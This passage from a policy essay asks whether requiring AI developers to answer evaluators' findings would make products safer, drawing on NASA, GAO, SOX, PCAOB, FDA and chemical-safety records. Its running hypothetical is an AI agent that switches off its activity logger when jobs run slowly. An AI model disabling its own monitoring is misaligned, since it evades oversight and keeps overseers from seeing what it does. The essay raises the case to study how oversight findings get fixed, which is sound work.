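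Supporters reasonably respond to the concern about candour by proposing that the duty begin only when the evaluator issues its final report. Until then, both sides could discuss and fix problems informally. But a problem the company fixed in that period might never enter the record, and an outsider couldn't tell it apart from one that lawyers had persuaded the evaluator not to report.

### A hundred findings

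Suppose an evaluator reports 100 findings about one system. Ten are serious and account for 90% of the expected harm, or 9% each. The other 90 are minor and account for the remaining 10%, or about 0.11% each. One serious finding therefore accounts for as much expected harm as 81 minor ones.

Two developers receive this list, and both repair every problem they mark as closed. A serious repair takes 13 days of work, and a minor one takes one day.

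| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious findings fixed | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Minor findings fixed | 52 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Fix rate | 60% | 95% |
| Days of work | 156 | 155 |
| Expected harm removed | about 78% | 55% |

Developer B has a much higher fix rate for the same effort, but it has left twice as much harm in place. It could have done this without cheating or being lazy. If a regulator, a board or a newspaper judges developers by the share of findings they close, a minor repair earns as much credit as a serious one for a thirteenth of the work, so a sensible manager will start with the minor ones. This result depends on harm being concentrated in a few findings, and Developer B would be the safer company if all 100 mattered equally.

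Supporters can reply that the argument so far is against counting closures, not against requiring answers. A disposition requirement doesn't have to include a fix rate. Developer A could comply fully by fixing 60 of its findings and giving reasons for deferring or accepting the other 40, two of which are serious enough that someone senior should sign for them. Requiring answers might even expose Developer B, because a competent reader of its replies would find five serious problems still open.

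I think the reply succeeds against the example as it stands, but doubters can add two points. Somebody will probably count closures anyway, since counting is easy and judging which findings are serious takes expertise. Answers also take time even when nobody counts them, and how much harm reduction is lost depends heavily on whose time they take. At half a day each, 100 answers would take Developer A 50 days. If it saved those days by skipping 50 minor repairs, it would lose less than 6 percentage points of its harm reduction. If the days came from the engineers working on serious findings, it would lose nearly four serious repairs, or about 35 points.

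### Where the two sides part

The disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. Do organisations fix more findings when they have to answer them? Supporters expect the fix rate to rise. Doubters expect more replies, and not necessarily more repairs.
2. Does the product become safer as findings close? Developer B shows how the fix rate could go up while safety goes down, even with honest repairs. Closing findings on paper would widen the gap.
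3. How do organisations use the right to refuse? Supporters rely on refusals to deal with mistaken findings. Doubters expect defensive rejection, in which a developer refuses a finding to avoid cost or liability and not because it is wrong.
4. Do developers give evaluators less access once findings carry a duty to answer? An evaluator who sees less will find less, so a large enough loss of access could cancel any gains from better answers.

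## Do tracked findings get fixed more often? Evidence from software verification and audit

A clean test of whether organisations fix more findings when they have to answer them would compare two similar groups that receive the same kinds of findings, with only one group required to reply. The difference between their fix rates (the share of findings corrected within a stated time) would be the effect of having to reply. Nobody seems to have run this test on spacecraft software, federal agencies or company accounts. Those fields do have long records of what happened to tracked findings, and a few comparisons between organisations that fixed their problems and those that didn't.

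### NASA's software verifiers

NASA's record is the closest of these to AI because the findings concern software. Engineers from its independent verification and validation programme check code that other people wrote, as the consultant did on California's BreEZe project. Under NASA's software engineering handbook, tracking and resolving the issues these engineers raise is part of meeting the agency's standards, so NASA projects work under something like a disposition requirement.

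The published results are hard to turn into a fix rate. According to NASA's *Economic Output, Education, and More*, which summarises fiscal year 2022, the programme identified and closed 26 high-priority risks affecting 15 projects. Calculating a fix rate also requires the number of risks the verifiers raised. The rate would be about 87% if they raised 30, but about 9% if they raised 300. The total also doesn't show how many issues the projects rejected, or whether the developers would have caught the same 26 problems on their own.

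Even a full count of closures could overstate how many defects were fixed. According to the handbook, NASA programmes typically close a defect for one flight and open a new record for the next. If engineers can't fix a defect before launch, they should write an operations note describing its effects and how to work around it. Suppose a spacecraft has ten known defects, and the engineers fix six and write notes for four. All ten records can be closed for that flight, giving a closure rate of 100% even though only 60% of the defects were fixed. The other four get new records later. Programmes also define severity differently, which has made it hard for NASA to compare them. An AI developer that replaces its models every few months could easily have the same problem, closing the logger finding for each model without ever fixing it.

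*Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) had better data. It followed the Space Shuttle's flight control software through several releases, using records from both the developer and the verification contractor, so it didn't rely on one side's account. It concluded that verification was valuable, though it had no unverified version of the software for comparison. It also concluded that some traditional measures of finding and repairing defects don't work for software with many releases.

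#### What verification is worth

Other researchers have tried to calculate how much money verification saves. They usually argue that an error costs much less to fix in a design document than in finished code, so the saving is the difference multiplied by the number of errors caught early.

Suppose verifiers cost $500,000 and find 100 errors that each cost $2,000 to fix straight away. If each repair would have cost $20,000 later, the verifiers save $1.8 million, or $3.60 for every dollar spent on them. If each would have cost $100,000 later, they save $19.60 per dollar. If the developer would have caught half of the errors just as early without help, both figures fall by half. The analyst usually has to assume both the later cost and the number of errors the developer would have missed.

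In 2008, NASA analysts reviewed such studies and found returns of between 1.5 and 12 times the investment, with no common way of calculating them. A NASA document once put the return at 83 to 1. *Rocket science and big money*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces how NASA used that ratio to claim savings of $1.6 billion. NASA multiplied the $19 million it had spent on verification in 2006, which covered only personnel, by 83, and did not measure the actual savings.

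In *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997) studied a smaller question more carefully. They reviewed the issue reports that verifiers had filed on the software for updating the Shuttle's flight data on launch day, to see how well the verifiers caught errors before coding and testing began. The results are useful for deciding when to bring verifiers in. But every issue in the data came from the verifiers and went through the same tracking system, so the study can't show what the developers would have done with untracked issues.

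*Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), a Virginia Tech report funded by NASA's Langley Research Center, did have a comparison group. It describes two development groups, only one of which had independent verification. The study was meant to test claims that verification finds faults earlier, shortens repairs and leaves a more robust product. The design is sensible for judging verification as a whole, but with only one group in each condition, a difference could come from the programmers' skill. The group with verifiers also had both extra people looking for faults and an obligation to deal with what they found, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

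NASA could probably make a better comparison using its own past projects. *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*, a report by the agency's inspector general, explains that NASA picks the software projects whose failure is most likely or would do the most damage, and in most years can't afford to verify all of them. In fiscal year 2014 it picked 17 and could fund only some. The unfunded projects would be a fairer comparison than NASA's ordinary software, because they were at least risky enough to be picked.

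### The six-month rule in federal agencies

The best fix rate comes from the US government, which has tracked audit recommendations under formal rules for more than 40 years. In 1982, OMB gave agencies six months to resolve a recommendation, which means deciding what to do about it. An agency that decides in month five to replace its accounting system has met the deadline, even if the new system takes four years.

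Comparing the years before and after 1982 does not cleanly show the effect of the stricter rule, because agencies already had instructions on audit follow-up. *Federal Agencies Actions To Improve Audit Resolution Systems* (GAO, 1981) attributes the growing backlog mostly to agencies' failure to comply with an earlier OMB circular, A-73. When the stricter rule arrived, GAO was also paying more attention and the White House had just been embarrassed over billions of dollars, so any improvement might have come from the attention rather than the rule.

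Agencies have missed the newer deadline too. In one region, the agency that runs Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, failed to issue its decisions within six months on 20 of 31 audit reports. Its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), had an active reminder system. HHS OIG (2019) describes how the department's inspector general sent the Medicare agency a monthly report on the status of its audit recommendations.

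#### GAO's implementation rate

GAO can't force agencies to follow its recommendations, but it checks whether they do. Every year it publishes the share of older recommendations that agencies have implemented. The figures in GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal year 2025 look like this:

| Fiscal year of the result | Year GAO made the recommendations | Time allowed | Implemented |
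|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2016 | 4 years | 77% |
| 2021 | 2017 | 4 years | 76% |
| 2022 | 2018 | 4 years | 77% |
| 2023 | 2019 | 4 years | 75% |
| 2024 | 2020 | 4 years | 70% |
| 2025 | 2020 | 5 years | 77% |

The last two rows describe the same recommendations, which GAO made in 2020. Agencies had implemented 70% of them after four years and 77% after five, so the increase does not show a recovery. GAO extended the time limit to five years because it had found that agencies keep working on recommendations in the fifth year, when the rate typically rises by about four points. This rise of seven points was larger than usual, but the rate was still below GAO's target of 80%. On the old four-year measure, the rate fell from 77% to 70% between 2020 and 2024. GAO says that problems have become more complex and more often involve several agencies.

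GAO counts a recommendation as implemented only after its staff verify and document what the agency did, by interviewing officials, reading documents or looking in the agency's databases. A senior executive then reviews each recommendation that the staff report as implemented. GAO gives no credit for partial implementation, so 77% is probably an underestimate of how much agencies do.

But it has no comparison group, because GAO tracks all its recommendations. Agencies might have implemented 70% of them without tracking, or 20%. Other GAO practices may also prompt agencies to act. GAO keeps a public database of open recommendations, its officials testify in Congress, and it writes to department heads about the items it considers most urgent.

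How quickly findings are fixed matters as much as how many are fixed. If agencies dealt with a constant share of what was left each year, reaching 77% after five years would mean dealing with about 25% of the remainder each year. That pace may be acceptable for a welfare programme that has existed since the 1960s, but a developer working at the same pace would have fixed only about a quarter of its findings by the time a model was a year old. By then, many of its customers might already have moved to a newer model.

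#### Publicity and letters to the top

In 2019, Congress passed a law requiring agencies to list open recommendations and their status in the budget documents they send to Congress. GAO's recommendations from fiscal year 2020, the first full year after the law, have the lowest four-year rate in the table. This doesn't prove that publicity failed, because those recommendations came out as the pandemic began and agencies obeyed the law unevenly. GAO found that 20 of the 24 agencies it reviewed generally included the two elements it looked for. *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found disappointingly few agencies in full compliance.

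GAO's letters to department heads single out priority recommendations, such as those that could save large sums or end serious mismanagement. One of GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports shows that the Defense Department implemented 17 of 79 (22%) in about a year. Another shows that Homeland Security implemented 5 of 39 (13%). In a 2026 letter published by the news site NASA Watch, GAO told NASA's administrator that the agency had implemented no priority recommendations since August 2025. NASA's overall five-year implementation rate was 72%.

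A letter to the head of an agency doesn't guarantee a quick fix, but these figures don't show that the letters are useless. GAO writes about recommendations that are still open, so agencies have often already implemented the easy ones.

The Defense Department's list also shows that a total can fall by more than the number of problems fixed. It shrank by 26 priority recommendations, from 79 to 53, but the department implemented 17. GAO removed the priority label from another 16 and added seven new ones. If a regulator published only the number of serious findings open at each AI company, readers could similarly overestimate how many had been fixed.

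Different ways of counting can produce the same percentage. In September 2026, HHS OIG's *Recommendations Tracker* listed 3,529 recommendations to the health department as implemented and closed, and 1,051 as unimplemented. That is also 77% implemented, but with no time limit. A department could raise this kind of figure without doing anything new, just by keeping its old successes on the list.

### When the same finding comes back

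The Single Audit Act requires universities, charities, cities and other bodies that spend a lot of federal money to hire an auditor. The threshold was $750,000 a year when GAO's *Single Audits* (2024) examined the system. A body with findings must write a corrective action plan, the federal agency that provided the money must decide whether the plan is adequate, and the next audit follows up on the old findings. Together, these rules are close to a full disposition requirement.

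Tracking findings doesn't always get them fixed. The Congressional Research Service's *Searching the Federal Audit Clearinghouse* cites a GAO report on grant recipients whose auditors had repeatedly found the same serious weakness for more than a decade. In several cases, federal agencies had a recipient's earlier corrective plan on file but gave it more money without first making sure that it had carried out the plan. GAO recommended that agencies make their decisions on time and develop procedures for imposing penalties.

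Such cases could be rare. ProcurementExpress' *Audit Findings*, an unofficial website that lists single audit results, marks 43.6% of its 458,406 entries as repeats. Its figures average 15 findings per audit, which suggests it counts some findings more than once, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

The repeat rate is also easy to misread. If 44% of this year's findings are repeats, organisations fixed 56% of last year's only if the total number of findings stayed the same. With 200 findings last year and 100 this year, 44 repeats would mean that organisations fixed 156 of the 200, or 78%. An organisation that stops receiving federal money may also drop out of the data with its problems unfixed, which would make them look fixed.

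Identifying repeat findings takes work. GAO traced each one through its reference number to the earlier finding it repeated, and found sequences of numbers that didn't make sense. An AI evaluator could avoid this by giving the finding that a model switched off its log one permanent number, and reusing that number for every later model that does the same.

### Management letters and material weaknesses

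A company's financial auditor mainly checks its accounts, but often notices problems with how the company runs its finances and may describe them in a management letter. For example, the same clerk might approve payments and reconcile the bank statements, which would make theft easy to hide. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer lists similar problems for local governments, including poorly documented controls and leaders who don't take controls seriously.

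American auditing standards require auditors to report the more serious weaknesses to the client in writing, but they don't require the client to reply. Many managers do reply, and a board, a bank or a public funder may insist on it, but a private company can usually file the management letter without answering. These letters should be a good place to compare findings that need an answer with findings that don't. However, they are mostly private, and it is hard for researchers to learn which comments recur from year to year.

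Far more is known about listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires managers of listed companies to assess financial controls every year and disclose any material weakness, meaning a flaw serious enough to leave a reasonable possibility that a significant accounting error will go uncaught. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. KPMG (2026) counted 238 companies that disclosed material weaknesses for fiscal year 2025, about 7% of the annual reports it examined. The year before, there were 311.

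Hammersley, Myers and Zhou (2012), in *The failure to remediate previously disclosed material weaknesses in internal controls*, compared companies that disclosed the same weaknesses two years running with companies that had fixed theirs. Companies were less likely to fix weaknesses when they had many of them or when the weaknesses affected the whole organisation. Companies with several lines of business, foreign operations or smaller audit committees (the groups of directors who oversee the accounts) were also less likely to fix them.

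Companies that left their weaknesses in place later missed filing deadlines more often and paid higher interest rates than companies that fixed them. The more weaknesses they had, the more their audit fees rose and the more likely their auditors were to resign. Supporters of a disposition requirement could take this as evidence that ignoring a finding harms a company. But it may equally be that being in trouble causes a company to lose its auditor, pay more to borrow and lack the money to repair its controls. Every company in the study had disclosed its weaknesses, so the comparison shows what kinds of company fix tracked findings, but not whether tracking helped.

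How often companies fix a weakness also depends on its type. *Material weakness remediation and earnings quality* (Bedard, Hoitash and colleagues, 2012) examined specific types separately and found that companies fixed some much more readily than others. A company's overall fix rate therefore depends partly on which problems it happened to have. If companies fix 90% of simple weaknesses and 30% of deep ones, a company with nine simple weaknesses and one deep one would be expected to fix 84%. A company with one simple weakness and nine deep ones would be expected to fix 36%, even if both companies tried equally hard.

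A company can disclose the same problem every year for a decade without fixing it. The National Law Review describes four companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised in 2019 because their financial controls had been inadequate for seven to ten consecutive years. All four had disclosed material weaknesses, but some took years to fix them even after SEC staff contacted them. The fines ranged from $35,000 to $200,000, which may well have been less than the cost of the repairs. The SEC presumably picked bad cases, so these companies may not be typical.

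#### The weaknesses nobody reported

Fix rates count only recorded problems. If a company has ten weaknesses, reports four and fixes three, its fix rate is 75%, but it has fixed only 30% of its weaknesses. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts because of errors caused by weak controls. Only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses at the time, and that share fell over the years. Some weaknesses go unreported because of honest mistakes, since auditors appear to miss most material weaknesses in the first year they exist.

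Companies also had reasons to keep quiet. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, a later study by Rice, Weber and Wu, found that among companies that corrected their accounts, those that had warned investors about weak controls were more likely to face class-action lawsuits and lose their managers than those that had said nothing. The researchers thought the law would need stringent enforcement to achieve its purpose, and accepted that this would be difficult. An AI company's lawyers might likewise advise against writing down an internal report about the logger, so that nobody can later ask why the company didn't act. One advantage of outside evaluators is that their findings are harder to hide.

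### The audit regulator's 12-month rule

Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate auditors. Its inspectors review a sample of each firm's audits, as well as the firm's quality controls, the systems meant to make all its audits sound. The board publishes its report on the audits but initially withholds its criticism of the controls.

The firm then has 12 months to fix the problems, and the board publishes the criticism only if it isn't satisfied with the fixes. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Publishes Extra Guidance on Remediation Process* (2024) explains that the act forbids the board to publish sooner. The board can therefore change how strictly it judges the fixes, but only Congress can remove the 12-month period.

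Under the rule, an audit firm can keep problems from being made public by fixing them within a year and having the fixes verified. This gives it a strong reason to act in time, though clients and investors never learn about the problems it fixed. By contrast, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would require an AI developer to publish a summary of its assessor's findings within 30 days, whether or not it had fixed anything.

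The board carried out this threat in 2011, when it published its criticism of Deloitte's quality controls. It had never before done this to one of the Big Four, the firms that audit most large companies. The accounting researcher Albert Nagy found in 2014 that audit firms lost market share after the board published such criticism, which suggests that clients pay attention to it.

The public record doesn't show how often the rule leads firms to make repairs, because it includes the failures but not the successes. In March 2026 the PCAOB published the withheld part of one report because the firm had not satisfied the board within 12 months (PCAOB, 2026), and in September 2026 it did the same with two more (PCAOB, 2026). Three failures would be a poor result out of ten firms but an excellent one out of 200. We also can't compare these firms with a group that received private criticism without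 the threat of publication, because no such group exists. In the Deloitte case, the board published its criticism more than three years after the original report, so a firm that fails to act may have much longer than 12 months before the public finds out.

As of September 2026 the rule was still in force, but the board was easing other demands. In 2024 it had adopted QC 1000, a new standard for firms' quality controls, and it later postponed the standard for a year. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year* reports that it did so because some firms had met problems the board thought they might not be able to solve in time. On 9 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) amended the standard, partly to reduce the cost of compliance, and removed a requirement for the largest firms to have someone from outside oversee their quality controls. Thomson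 Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* reports an objection that the board had overstated the cost of this oversight. The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, replied that the benefits were less certain than supporters believed.

The easing makes recent results hard to interpret. In 2025, inspectors found far fewer serious deficiencies in the Big Four's audits than in 2024. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the odds that chance explains the drop at 1 in 14,000. The drop could instead reflect a change in the audits, the inspectors' methods or the regulator's attitude. These deficiencies concern individual audits, not the quality controls that the 12-month rule covers. But anyone who measures a rule's success by how few problems the regulator reports also risks mistaking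 laxer inspection for improvement. For example, a new head of AI security at the Commerce Department could halve the number of serious findings in a year by licensing less thorough assessors.

### What else could produce a high fix rate

Of these figures, supporters would most like to use GAO's 77%. GAO's staff check the fixes themselves, which largely deals with the worry that agencies exaggerate. These checks are needed because agencies sometimes agree to a recommendation on paper with no plan to carry it out, as Paul (2026) reports in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open*. Under a disposition requirement with no follow-up check, each of these agreements would be recorded as a decision to fix.

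GAO tries to make recommendations that are specific, feasible and cost-effective, and to address them to people with the authority to act. This is good practice. Paul, who has worked both at OMB and in an inspector general's office, finds that clear recommendations are easier to close than vague ones or those that cover several problems at once. But an audit office that aims for 80% implementation also has some reason to avoid recommendations that agencies will resist.

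The logger finding shows how much the choice can matter. The evaluator could recommend moving the logger to a separate machine, which might take the company's engineers three weeks. It could instead recommend adding a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to leave the logger alone, which the company would probably do the same afternoon. Either fix would raise the evaluator's implementation rate by the same amount, even though with the second the agent might still switch off the log when a job ran slowly.

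Trivial requests alone don't explain the 77%. If GAO asked only for easy things, agencies would hardly need five years, and Paul attributes many of the delays to inherently difficult problems and to shortages of money and staff. It is still uncertain how much of the work agencies would have done anyway, and how much is due to the written reply, the annual check, the public database or a hearing in Congress.

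None of the other evidence separates these causes either:

| Setting | Pressures that come along with tracking | Comparison group | What the comparison can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA software | The danger and cost of a failed mission | One development group with verifiers and one without | Verification as a whole |
| GAO recommendations | Annual checks, a public database, letters to department heads, hearings | None | Nothing about tracking |
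| Single audits | A new audit every year, possible loss of grants | None | Nothing about tracking |
| Material weaknesses | Public disclosure, lenders, auditors, SEC fines | Companies that fixed their weaknesses and companies that didn't | Which companies make repairs |
| The 12-month rule | The threat of publication, further inspections | Audit firms before and after publication | What publicity costs a firm |

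Paul's account suggests that agencies act on recommendations in large part because of the pressures on them. Progress depends on leaders caring about the recommendations and often stalls when those leaders change, and hearings or conditions on an agency's budget are strong motivators. The Single Audit cases support this, since recipients could leave a weakness in place for years and still receive money. If that is right, a duty to answer findings would raise the fix rate mainly where someone is ready to use the answers. It would raise the rate much less at an AI company whose regulator only checked that the answers had been submitted.

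A simple experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. An AI assessor could require written answers to a randomly chosen half of its less serious findings, then retest both halves six months later. The company would know about every finding, and the assessor would check every repair, so any difference in the fix rate would come from having to answer. It would be wise to require an answer to every serious finding.

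## Does closing a finding make the product safer? Evidence from quality systems and industrial accidents

A high fix rate is useful only if the fixes work. An organisation can record a finding as closed after repairing the wrong part of a machine or asking staff to be more careful. To learn whether anything became safer, someone has to examine the repairs or look at injuries and accidents.

American rules have long required medical device manufacturers to follow set steps when dealing with a problem, including checking the fix.

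### Corrective and preventive action

Device makers call the procedure corrective and preventive action (CAPA). Suppose a company makes infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, and 12 hospitals complain that a pump's low-battery alarm didn't sound. Under the rule in force until February 2026, the company had to search its complaints, repair records, audits and other quality data for signs of a recurring problem. It then had to investigate the cause, which might be that the supplier of the alarm's loudspeaker had switched to a glue that softens in heat. Next, it had to identify what would correct the problem and prevent it from recurring, and verify that the fix worked and didn't harm the pump in some other way. Finally, it had to change its procedures, tell the staff responsible, report to management and document everything.

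Replacing the 12 faulty loudspeakers is a correction, because it deals only with pumps that have already failed. Going back to the old glue is corrective action, because it removes the cause. Checking another pump that uses the same supplier but hasn't failed yet is preventive action. In the logger example, blocking the agent's access in the nine tasks where it misbehaved would be only a correction.

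For most of the 2010s and into the 2020s, inadequate CAPA procedures topped the yearly lists of faults that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors cited at device makers. This is partly because, under the FDA's old inspection method, even a short routine inspection covered CAPA, whereas an inspector could leave design controls for another visit. Problems from every other part of a company also end up in its CAPA files, where faults are easy to find. An inspector can see from the paperwork that a company never tested a fix, but would need an engineer and a laboratory to show that the fix was bad. The citations are good evidence that many companies follow the procedure poorly, but they don't show how many unsafe devices resulted.

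Quality managers often complain of the opposite problem, which they call "death by CAPA". Companies open an action for almost everything, because an inspector might ask why they hadn't, and they learn little from most of them. This is hard to measure, but limited time could explain it. A team with 1,000 hours a year for investigations can spend 50 hours on each of 20 actions, which may be enough to discover the change of glue. If it opens 200 actions, it has five hours for each, which is enough to write "operator error" and schedule retraining. The team would close ten times as many actions and might well prevent fewer failures.

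#### The rule of February 2026

The FDA's new quality rule took effect on 2 February 2026. NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026) explains that the rule makes an international standard, ISO 13485, the core of the requirements for most device makers and adds a few FDA provisions to avoid gaps. Companies still have to investigate causes, act on them and review whether the action worked. Corrective action under the standard should also be in proportion to the problem's effects, which gives a company some grounds for not opening a full investigation into a minor defect such as a smudged label.

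Inspections changed more than the duties did. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, the agency retired its old inspection technique on the same day. *QMSR Is Live, QSIT Is Gone*, a guide from the consultancy The FDA Group, reports that CAPA is no longer a mandatory part of most types of inspection, while failures of risk management can now lead to the worst inspection result. CAPA may therefore rank lower among common citations even if no company has become better at it.

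Inspectors can also now read companies' internal audit reports and management reviews. The old rule excluded these from inspection, and Jones Day's *FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule* (2024) points out that the new one has no such exclusion. The law firm King & Spalding adds that the FDA could already review the corrective and preventive actions (CAPAs) that came out of an audit under the old rule. An inspector can now compare the audit reports with the CAPAs and notice a finding that never led to action. But the old exclusion was meant to encourage frank audits, and auditors may write more cautiously if the FDA can read their reports.

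Neither version of the rule guarantees that closures are verified. A device maker normally reviews for itself whether its actions worked, and FDA inspectors visit only occasionally.

### The Williams Geismar explosion

A company at a chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, accepted a safety recommendation and recorded it as complete but left the danger in place, and two men died. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot punish anyone, traced the failure back 12 years in *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016).

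The plant, run by the energy company Williams, makes ethylene and propylene, which are raw materials for plastics. One of its distillation columns separated propylene from propane. Two reboilers, steel vessels more than 18 feet long, supplied the heat. Hot water ran through tubes inside them and boiled the surrounding propane. In the original design, both reboilers ran all the time and were open to the column, so the pressure relief valve on top of the column could release excess pressure from either one.

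The tubes gradually clogged, and cleaning them meant stopping the column. In 2001 Williams installed valves so that one reboiler could run while workers cleaned the other and then kept it on standby. But shutting the new valves also cut the standby reboiler off from the relief valve.

Federal rules required Williams to review the safety of this change before making it, but the company did the review after the plant was running with the new valves. Managers from six departments filled out a checklist and indicated that the valves didn't need to be locked open. Management also approved a separate 21-question start-up form, even though nobody had answered the question about whether the relief valves were properly connected.

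#### The recommendation

In 2006 a team carrying out a hazard review, which the law requires at least every five years, noticed that the reboilers might not have enough pressure relief. It recommended that Williams consider locking open at least one valve on each reboiler. Plants usually do this with a car seal, a device that holds a valve in position.

More than three years later, in January 2010, Williams marked the recommendation "Complete". Workers had sealed open a valve on the running reboiler, but the valves on the standby reboiler were still shut and had no seals.

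The CSB thought the likely cause was a misunderstanding. The contractor who led the 2006 review had wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at the same time. People who knew the plant would have found it odd to lock a standby reboiler open, and some may have thought that standby equipment didn't need pressure relief. Nobody had to resolve the confusion, because closing an action item required only a message to the coordinator who kept the list.

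Williams had two more chances to find the problem. In 2008 an outside engineer reviewing the plant's relief valves found the same gap and emailed a Williams engineer two ways to close it. Williams opened no new action item because it was already planning to seal both reboilers. In the next hazard review, in 2011, the reviewers relied on the tracking system and nobody checked the reboilers themselves. They listed the seals on both as existing safeguards and rated excess pressure "improbable".

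The 2011 team did notice that the engineering drawing showed no seals and asked for an update. In May 2012 the employee in charge of the drawings wrote in an email that, according to the plant's list of seals, only the reboiler in service was to be sealed open, and added a matching note to the drawing. Williams marked that recommendation complete as well.

#### 13 June 2013

By June 2013, Reboiler B had been on standby for 16 months. Propane had got into it, perhaps through a valve that leaked or that somebody opened by mistake, and it had no gauge to show this. On the morning of 13 June, the flow of hot water through the running reboiler was falling. An operations supervisor suspected a clog and tried to discuss switching reboilers with the operations manager, who wasn't available. At 8:33 the supervisor probably opened the hot water valves on Reboiler B.

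The propane warmed and expanded but could not escape. About three minutes later the vessel, which had a maximum working pressure of 300 pounds per square inch, burst at somewhere between 674 and 1,212, and the propane ignited in a fireball. Zach Green, 29, an operator working nearby, died at the scene. The supervisor, Scott Thrower, 47, died of his burns the next day. Another 167 people reported injuries, nearly all of them contractors working on an expansion of the plant. The plant stayed shut for 18 months, and federal workplace regulators fined Williams $36,000.

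#### What a check would have had to cover

Williams would have met a bare disposition requirement, because it recorded the 2006 recommendation, decided to act on it and closed it. Closing it may even have been worse than leaving it open, since an open item would have given the 2011 team a reason to ask about it.

Someone who walked to Reboiler B would have seen a shut valve with no seal on it. But a visitor who only compared the valves with the plant's list of seals would have missed the problem, because the list said that only the running reboiler needed a seal. The employee who updated the drawing in 2012 relied on that list, so the drawing repeated its mistake. The visitor needed to start from the original danger and check whether gas in each reboiler could reach a relief valve.

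Sealing both reboilers correctly would still have been a fairly weak fix. Industry guidance cited by the CSB assumes that a car seal fails about one time in ten when a plant needs it, and a relief valve one time in 100. After the explosion, Williams put a relief valve on each reboiler, tightened its procedure for closing action items, and began checking drawings against the equipment before each hazard review. CSB's *Status Change Summary* shows that the board had also recommended independent safety audits at the plant and later accepted the company's response.

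Geismar is one case, and the CSB studied it because the reboiler exploded, so it doesn't show how often plants close items wrongly without an accident. The CSB also blamed other failures, including the lack of a procedure for the work the supervisor was doing. An AI developer could still easily make the same mistake by moving the logger for the model its customers use, closing the finding, and forgetting the backup model that takes over during an outage.

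### Weak fixes in hospitals

Researchers have graded far more fixes in hospitals than in chemical plants. After a serious incident, such as an operation on the wrong part of the body, hospitals often carry out a root cause analysis, which looks for underlying causes and recommends changes. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed a scale to grade these recommendations. Strong ones change equipment, buildings or processes so that safety depends less on what people remember to do. Medium ones, such as checklists, help people but still rely on them. Weak ones, such as training and warning labels, depend on people changing their behaviour.

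*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) graded every recommendation from root cause analyses in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia, over about five years. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) did the same for two years of analyses in Hong Kong. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) took a sample from three Australian states.

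| Study | Period | Reviews | Recommendations | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | 2010–2015 | 227 | 1,137 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 2016–2018 | 214 | 760 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 2022–2023 | 300 | 1,006 | 6% | 51% | 43% |

Bowditch and colleagues sometimes gave one recommendation several grades, so their percentages are shares of grades, not of recommendations. The researchers also adapted the scale in different ways, so small differences between the rows are unreliable. But strong recommendations were rare in all three studies. In Victoria, 165 of the 227 reviews contained none.

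The Hong Kong result is the most relevant to a disposition requirement, because hospitals there work under something similar. They must send each report within eight weeks to the head office of the Hospital Authority, which runs the city's public hospitals. Hospital representatives then meet head office staff every six months to review progress on the recommendations. Despite this follow-up, 61% of the recommendations were for training and education. In one case, a patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic, partly because a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist hadn't communicated clearly. The review recommended telling staff about the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting. The hospital could complete both within weeks, and the same miscommunication could still happen again.

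Kwok and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to a lack of expertise. Hong Kong's hospital authority had last run central training in root cause analysis in 2009, and most investigators had received no formal training in it in the past decade. Bowditch and colleagues add that investigators may doubt that anyone will carry out their recommendations, and that managers can struggle to support changes they can't afford. A duty to answer could make this worse if investigators started to recommend only what a hospital could easily finish.

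The grade of the actions can matter more than the number closed. Suppose a certain mistake happens 100 times a year, each training session cuts the remaining mistakes by a tenth, and redesigning the equipment cuts them by 80%. A hospital that closed five actions by running five training sessions would still have 59 mistakes a year, compared with 20 at a hospital that closed one action by redesigning the equipment.

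Those percentages are invented, and good real ones are scarce. The scale ranks fixes by how well they should work, not by measured results. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of 11 studies by Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), found none with comprehensive data on whether incidents happened again. One study reported that similar incidents recurred despite repeated investigations. In another, local managers judged that 84% of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better, and that none had made things worse. This is some evidence that even ordinary fixes help, although the managers were rating improvements at their own hospitals.

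### Downgraded deficiencies on the F-35

An organisation can also get rid of its serious findings by deciding that they aren't serious. In the F-35, a fighter jet that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies, a Category 1 deficiency is critical and could jeopardise safety, security or another requirement, while a Category 2 deficiency could impede a mission.

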